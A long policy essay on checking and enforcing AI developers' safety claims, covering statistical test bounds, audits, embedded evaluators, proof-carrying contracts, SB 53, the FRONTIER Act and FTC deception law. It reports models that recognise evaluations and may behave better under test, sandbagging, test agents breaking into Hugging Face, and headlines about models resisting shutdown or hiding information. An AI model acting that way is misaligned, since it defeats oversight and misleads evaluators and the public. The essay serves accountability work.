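Some safety statements come down to a rate, such as how often a safeguard fails. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians look for the rate that would produce it only 5% of the time:

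(1 − r)^n = 0.05

For small rates, r is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A service with a million requests a day could fail nearly 3,000 times a day and still be within that limit. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clean trials.

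Even a good safeguard may fail at least once in 300,000 trials. If the developer claims a failure rate of one in 100,000 and the true rate is one in a million, the chance of this is 26%. A contract that took the developer's escrow after a single failure would therefore often punish an honest developer. Allowing one failure cuts the chance of losing the escrow to about 8%, but the developer then needs about 474,000 trials for the same confidence.

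Disproving a claimed failure rate takes less testing than proving it. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, 100,000 trials would produce one failure on average, and five or more only about 0.4% of the time. A challenger who found five failures in that many trials would have a strong case that the true rate is higher.

The 3/n bound fails if the trials are not independent. Asking a model the same 100 questions 3,000 times each shows much about how it answers those questions but very little about how it answers others. The bound also fails if the tests do not resemble real use. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Attackers also choose the requests most likely to succeed. Finding no failures on ordinary requests therefore puts no upper bound on how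 often a determined attacker will succeed.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also be able to tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This does little harm if the model behaves the same way in both. But if it behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean test record mainly shows how it behaves in tests.

Anthropic accepted in its August risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also discussed sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test. If a model sandbagged a test of biological-weapons knowledge, its developer could sincerely announce that the model lacked a capability it had.

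Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness with tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of automated audit transcripts for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, the readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers cannot know how far to discount the test results.

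The discount could be large. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and recognised 90% of tests, only 30,000 of 300,000 clean trials would provide evidence about ordinary use. The bound would loosen from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If the model recognised 99% of tests, the bound would be one in 1,000.

Anthropic told prospective investors much the same in general terms. According to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, the version of its prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026 called possible evaluation awareness "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic also warned that people may discover some of its models' abilities only after release, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. These warnings make it harder to accuse the company of hiding the problem from investors.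 But the risk-factor section of its public filing runs to almost 70,000 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), and few customers will read it. If a developer that had made such an admission also advertised, without qualification, that tests had shown its model to be safe, a claimant could cite the admission as evidence that the advertisement was misleading.

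### What audits can establish

Brundage and his co-authors propose regular audits of leading AI developers, in which outside experts use confidential information to check each developer's safety claims. Auditors would interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, records of computing use, and governance documents. Their access would depend on the purpose of the audit and how certain its conclusions needed to be.

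The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. This level is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

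An audit at today's standard can catch mistakes and careless lies, which makes false statements easier to prove, but a clean result does not rule out careful deception. Several of the co-authors work at organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, so they have some stake in more auditing, though they are frank about its current limits.

Audit findings also go out of date. Developers constantly change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A claimant would need a finding that covers the date of the disputed statement, because an audit from months earlier might be of little help.

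### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. In September, Amodei pledged to allow this at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

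Anthropic let METR in first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a lot:

| Evaluator | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information; narrow redactions |
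| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions and must approve staff for open discussions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review, due to start in early December 2026, of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses; OpenAI can request redactions |
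| METR at OpenAI | A search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish. A favourable review is much weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked it. Even METR cannot see legally privileged material, which would probably include any lawyer's warning about a doubtful safety statement.

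OpenAI's programme fell short of what many researchers had expected. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That will discourage the employees who know that a statement is false. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its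 choice of evaluators but does not think it meets Altman's promise.

Apollo's pilot does have two features that would help a later claimant, the first of which is its focus on specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that someone would detect the reasoning behind it. One recorded attempt would refute the third claim, but a log with no recorded attempts would support it only to the extent that the monitoring could detect them.

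The other is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This gives OpenAI a way to keep awkward remarks out of the report. But a formal attestation is a precise, dated representation by the company, and would be far easier to enforce than most of what developers publish. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

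Redactions limit the public's ability to check a claim more than a court's. Readers have to rely on the evaluator's word about what is missing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. A court could order a party to produce the full text confidentially. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the evaluator will not hold the only complete copy.

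### Incidents, insiders and subpoenas

An incident can expose a false statement that no audit caught. If a developer claimed that its test environments were sealed off from the internet, and an agent inside one of them attacked another company, the attack would be strong evidence against the claim. Investigators would still have to show that the environment could already reach the internet when the developer made the claim.

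They also need time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, but spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A court would want to know which findings a person had confirmed. California's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so a lawsuit could involve much more material.

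Employees may know that a safety statement is false long before any incident. They can explain which records matter and whether a process was a formality. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith and says they may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general.

Employees may not feel safe relying on this. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. A whistleblower may also know only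 part of what happened, or have a grievance, so an adjudicator will usually want documents as well.

A subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, can reach the messages and files that OpenAI's evaluators cannot see. It does not require the developer's consent, but it normally excludes privileged communications and cannot recover logs that nobody kept. A public authority can often demand documents while it is still deciding whether to sue, but in the United States a private claimant must usually first file a complaint detailed enough to survive dismissal. An incident report, an audit or a whistleblower may supply those details.

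### Who pays the checker

Illinois law requires some audits, but developers have mostly chosen their own evaluators and negotiated the terms privately. An evaluator that hopes for more work, or just continued access, has a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture tests that principle. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, and acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to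 stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has other business with Anthropic to protect. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody in that position should be an embedded evaluator.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and office space, approves the staff, and decides on requests for more access. Charitable funding may also be too small for the job. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they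 check. A common fund would be one way to do this, if all developers paid into it and somebody else assigned the auditors.

### What software can prove

For very narrow claims, software can replace some of this trust with mathematical proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that binds an AI agent to formal rules. In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and must choose hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

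The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can act only through a few approved tools. Before each action, it must supply a proof that the action will not break the rules. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. The Airlock also holds €300 in escrow. If the agent proves that it has confirmed the hotels and that the consulate has granted the visa, the agency gets the money without the family's approval. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass, the family gets a refund.

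These guarantees hold even for a malicious agent, because the Airlock checks only what the agent does. For the same reason, they don't show whether the underlying model is honest or lacks a capability. The family and the agency must also trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the formal description of each tool. If the booking tool's description left out one of its fees, the agent could supply a valid proof and still overspend.

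A developer could perhaps use a similar system to back a claim that no agent in its research cluster can copy a model's weights to an outside address. Every route out of the cluster would have to pass through the Airlock, which would be hard to achieve, since Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the system only for one agent under one contract. The parties check the Airlock by remote attestation, in which hardware certifies the software running on it. This technique might be useful sooner, to help show that a specified safeguard was active without relying entirely on the developer's logs.

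### Designing a trigger

"The developer forfeits its shares if its safety statements prove false" is a poor trigger because it does not specify which statements count, who decides whether they are false, by when, or how certain that person or body must be.

Suppose instead that a developer says a filter checks all public requests to its model for attempts to get help with biological weapons. The developer could agree to forfeit shares in escrow if the filter was off on any public service for more than 24 hours in total during 2027. Logs can establish whether this happened. But a filter that was on and blocked nothing would satisfy the contract, so the parties should add a minimum success rate on test requests that the developer has not seen. They have to set a realistic number of requests and allowed failures, because even good filters occasionally miss something.

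The parties should name a decider and a replacement when they sign, since neither side will agree to a strict decider once a dispute has begun. The developer is a bad choice, as Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests. Proof-carrying contracts offer a useful model. For questions of judgement, such as whether a hotel is good enough, the parties agree on an "expert" in advance, perhaps a particular AI model with a particular prompt. Its first verdict on any given evidence stands, so nobody can keep asking until they get a better answer. A technical panel with a contractual right to see the logs and interview staff privately would be more suitable for the filter.

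The contract needs a deadline for claims as well as dates for the period it covers. If the escrow agent returns the shares when the deadline passes, the developer gains by delaying, so any time the developer spends withholding records should not count toward the deadline. A few weeks would be too short for most audits, but having no deadline would tie up the shares indefinitely and leave the panel to judge old events from fading memories.

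The standard of proof might require the panel to find it more likely than not that the filter was off, or to be almost certain. A stricter standard protects honest developers, but more money must then be at stake to deter liars. The contract should also cover missing evidence. If it treats any gap in the logs longer than an hour as time when the filter was off, the developer cannot benefit from deleting logs.

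No comparable event would settle whether risk is low, so the parties would have to choose a substitute, such as a named reviewer finding that the developer left a contrary test result out of its risk report. That would catch a developer that hid evidence, but not one that reported everything and misjudged the risk.

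## Frontier AI laws that prohibit false safety statements

A legislature can impose a trigger on every developer, including those that would refuse to sign a contract containing one. California's legislature did so in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What developers must publish

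SB 53 places different duties on two groups of companies, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full act. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

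A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, precautions when a model crosses one, protection of unreleased model weights, use of outside assessors, and risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

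Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must include little more than basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are not made public.

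The biggest developers were already publishing most of this. The important change is that a large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every highly capable model, and the company skips the test for one of them. In 2025 a reader of the framework would have struggled to find a legal claim. Under SB 53, skipping the test breaks the law even if the company never claims to have run it, and falsely claiming to have run it may be a second violation.

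So a promise or a description of a process becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. The company still chooses most of what the framework contains. It doesn't have to make demanding promises, and it can change the ones it has made. SB 53 wouldn't prevent a developer from dropping a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, provided that it published and explained the change.

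### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about its management of that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

As written, the ban would apply not only to the documents that the act requires but also to a blog post, an interview or a letter to an official. Unlike claimants under many other laws, the attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on a statement or lost money because of it. Because the ban also covers misleading statements, a developer that ran a test ten ways and published only the best score could violate it even if the score was accurate.

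The subject matter is much narrower. A catastrophic risk, under the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
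- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 would therefore not cover a lie about how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, even if the advice hurt thousands of people in separate incidents. Investors' losses on their shares do not count towards the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

The act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that outside biologists had tested a model, but never asked anyone, might satisfy the first condition and fail the second. The act does not specify who has to prove good faith or its absence, which could decide a close case.

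The exception applies only to statements. A developer that honestly misunderstands its own framework and so breaks it has no equivalent defence in the text, although a court must consider the severity of the violation when setting the penalty.

Two other provisions should make false statements a little easier to prove. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the redacted information for five years. The act also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Protected reports can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. Two of the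 employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believed that their contacts with evaluators were the real reason.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under these provisions, and only against a large frontier developer. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but the act sets no penalty. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, and legislators reduced it in the same amendments that added the good-faith exception.

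The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very little relative to these companies' revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes. Even for a developer that only just qualifies as large, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

A $1 million penalty would not deter the lie about a biosecurity test in the earlier example, which was worth $500 million, even if the state were certain to prove it. A single penalty can only deter lies worth less than $1 million, and hardly any lie that a developer would have reason to tell about a leading model is worth so little.

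The attorney general could allege many violations at once, but the act does not specify how to count them. The same false sentence in a system card, a blog post and three interviews might be one violation or five. If the chance of proof were 20%, as in the easier of the earlier examples, the lie worth $500 million would be unprofitable only if it counted as more than 2,500 violations, each with the maximum penalty.

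A developer caught lying might also lose customers, and other claimants might be able to use the state's evidence. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so California can use those as well. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reported that the state's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. It is unclear whether the suit also invokes SB 53.

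### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's allegation that the release lacked safeguards required by OpenAI's own framework.

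The argument is about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists dangerous capabilities, the harm each could cause and the safeguards the company will require. A model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the safeguards column requires strong protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no other condition.

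In the neighbouring column, which describes the possible harm, OpenAI explains that a model able to get past its technical controls could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. But it describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. It also wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of such a model needed the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence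 that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, not at the same time. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

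The critics have the better case on the wording alone, because the safeguards column states a plain requirement and the condition about autonomy appears only in the column beside it. OpenAI's case is stronger if a court considers the purpose of the safeguards, because the second column describes the danger from a misaligned model only in combination with autonomy.

Another part of the framework gives OpenAI some support. It requires a misalignment safeguards report for any model that has both long-range autonomy and a High capability in any category. If High cybersecurity capability alone already required misalignment safeguards, this rule would be partly redundant, though it would still be needed for models whose only High capability was in biology.

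Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its evidence on autonomy was thin. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule it out, yet it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy despite having no good test for it.

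The system card contains one piece of contrary evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and saw it still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes the assumption look less reliable, though it does not show that the model could plan and complete an attack without direction.

OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for signs of misalignment for five months. But it reviewed their activity only afterwards, and it accepted that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

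Under SB 53 these facts could support two separate claims. The first is that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. This claim depends on what the table means and whether the internal deployment was large-scale. OpenAI's sincerity would be no defence. No court has yet decided how to read a safety framework, but courts in contract cases often read ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it. If a California court did the same here, OpenAI would be in a difficult position.

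The other possible claim, that OpenAI made a false or misleading statement about its compliance, looks weaker. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation and the weakness of its autonomy tests in the system card on the day of the release, so readers could judge both. The company would also argue that its interpretation was honest and reasonable.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official outcome has become public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its own choice, follow it, and tell the truth about it. The requirement is even weaker if a company can decide what its plan meant on the day it releases the model.

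### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's similar RAISE Act also combines compulsory publication with a ban on false statements. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 New York cannot yet penalise anyone under it.

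Tripling the penalty for repeat offenders makes little difference to a company with $65 billion in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 is more promising because it requires outside audits. California only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, so the developer can use them sparingly.

An audit mostly makes violations easier to prove, which reduces the penalty needed to deter them. Even so, the $2.5 billion minimum penalty in the easier of the earlier examples far exceeds what these state laws provide for a single violation. But an auditor might well have asked OpenAI in January what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, when the company could still change the safeguards or the wording before release.

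### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte of California, would create national rules requiring developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports much like those in California. But its ban on false statements differs from California's in several ways.

The bill would apply only to transparency reports, so it would not cover a false claim in a framework or an interview. The government would also have to prove that the developer knew its statement was inaccurate. That would be harder than proving a violation of SB 53, which excuses a false statement only if the company was reasonable in making it. The bill also excepts reasonable statements made in good faith, but this exception would rarely matter, because someone who knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly make it in good faith.

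The ban is broader in other respects. It does not require the inaccuracy to be material, and it would prohibit a developer from knowingly conveying a "false impression" about anything the report must include. That would fit cases where every sentence is accurate but the developer has left out the bad results. The penalties would also apply to smaller frontier developers.

The maximum is again $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. If a court accepted that a false report continues to violate the law while it remains on the developer's website, the penalties could reach $365 million in a year. Even if proof were certain, they would take about 500 days to match the value of the $500 million lie. Unlike a single fine, the daily count would give a developer that discovers a falsehood a reason to correct it quickly.

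The US attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had opted into the federal reporting system. They could also ask a court to order compliance.

The bill would require large developers to commission an annual audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Auditors would have access to staff and unredacted records. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the results, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, including any material departures from its framework.

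Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

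The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An assessor that was lenient to please a client would therefore risk its whole business.

### Fines as a share of turnover

The EU AI Act relies more on reports to officials than on statements to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break their obligations or give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

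For a company with $65 billion in annual turnover, 3% is almost $2 billion. A fine of that size would deter the $500 million lie if the chance of proof were above roughly 26%. None of the American laws allows a fine close to that for a single violation. A maximum set as a percentage also rises with the company's revenue, whereas California's $1 million becomes less significant every year.

The European rule also has a large gap. It covers only information supplied to the Commission, so a company that made a false claim in a marketing campaign would be exposed under the rule only if it repeated the claim in its documents for the Commission or in its answers to the Commission's questions. A careful liar would tell the public one thing and the Commission another, but the contradiction would be excellent evidence for anyone suing under a deception law.

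### Legal protection that a developer can lose

As an alternative to fines, the state can give a developer something valuable, such as protection from lawsuits, and take it away if the developer misbehaves. This protection works like a hostage in Williamson's sense, except that the state supplies it.

Illinois legislators considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for certain catastrophic harms if it had published its safety protocols and transparency reports. The shield would not have covered harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

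These conditions work poorly against false statements, because a developer that publishes a false report has still published a report. Unless a court decided that a false report does not count, the developer would keep its shield for any harm it caused through mere carelessness. A better condition would also require the published documents to be true.

The threat of losing the shield would also do little to deter lying. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example can't lose more than its $5 billion in assets, so at a 1% risk of catastrophe, protection from liability is worth an average of $50 million. If there is a 20% chance that someone proves its safety statements false after a catastrophe, lying costs it an average of $10 million in lost protection. A developer that gains $500 million from lying would still come out ahead, so it will lie.

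Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, has proposed a broader exchange. Under his voluntary scheme, the government would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. Such claims could be far more common than catastrophes. If a developer would otherwise expect to pay $1 billion a year in these claims, losing certification would cost it that much each year, whether or not a disaster ever happened.

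The certifier could withdraw this protection if the developer failed to meet the standards. The immunity would also not apply if the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful, so lying about safety could directly forfeit it. The government could revoke the licence of a certifier that negligently ignored violations. However, developers would choose their certifiers, and certifiers competing for business might be tempted to scrutinise them less.

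Both schemes have an advantage over SB 53, which relies on one public official to bring a case. Injured people would have to overcome the shield to get compensation, so they would have a strong reason to look for evidence that removes it, including evidence of deceit under Ball's rule. The drawback is that people who cannot find such evidence may get nothing, even when the developer was careless.

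In the White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it does not forfeit any money or legal protection under it. But California could penalise a company under SB 53 for falsely claiming to have introduced the controls, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk.

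## Deception suits by attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

SB 53 covers only statements about catastrophic risk, but much older laws cover false claims about almost anything a company sells. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a 1938 federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce, and at least twelve states used theirs to sue OpenAI in 2026.

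### From statement to remedy

If a developer claimed on its website that it tests experimental AI agents only in environments sealed off from the internet, an FTC lawyer challenging the claim would follow the agency's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. Under that policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material.

The lawyer first has to identify the statement, which does not have to be in an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the state's deception laws could apply to press releases and letters in which Nike defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included its customers. A web page or system card about a developer's testing would probably count for the same reason. An executive's essay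 on the future of AI might not, because the US Constitution protects speech on public questions much more strongly than commercial speech.

The FTC judges a statement by the impression the whole page gives to a reasonable member of its audience. A network engineer may know that a "sealed" environment often has a guarded channel for downloading software, but a parent or a small business would probably assume that it had no connection at all. If the page addresses the general public, the developer cannot defend the statement by relying on the engineer's reading.

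The lawyer must then show that the statement, understood in that way, was false or that the developer lacked adequate support for it. The FTC must also show that the statement was likely to influence customers' decisions, but it presumes this for express claims and for claims about health or safety. It does not have to prove intent to deceive or find a customer who read the statement.

The FTC's remedies for a first deception are fairly weak. The case usually ends in an order to stop, and the agency can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of that order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering customers' money through the courts. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation, so for now they are the bigger financial threat.

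### Evidence before the claim

In 1972, in a case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment Un-Burn, the FTC announced the substantiation rule, which requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making the claim. The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that says "tests show" a claim is true must have tests that show it.

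The substantiation rule makes the claim that the environment was sealed much easier to litigate. To prove the claim false, the FTC would have to reconstruct how the developer had set up its network on a particular day, and the logs may no longer exist. Under the rule, the FTC can instead ask what evidence the developer had when it published the page. If nobody had tried to break out of the environment by then, the developer may well lose even if the environment was sealed. The FTC still has to prove that the evidence was inadequate, but the developer has to produce it.

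In the harder of the earlier examples, a false statement was worth $500 million and had only a 5% chance of being proved false, so at least $10 billion had to be at stake. If asking for the evidence raised that chance to 50%, $1 billion would be enough. The rule can also punish a developer that made a true statement without checking it, but a developer can largely avoid that risk by testing before it makes a statement and keeping its records.

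This gives developers a reason to test, the opposite of the incentive that worried Ramakrishnan, because making the claim without the test is unlawful. A developer can still avoid testing by not making the claim.

The rule helps less with a claim that catastrophic risk is low, because experts have not agreed on how much evidence such a claim needs. A developer could point to a long risk report and several reviewers who agreed with it. A developer that had good evidence but turned out to be wrong would not violate the rule.

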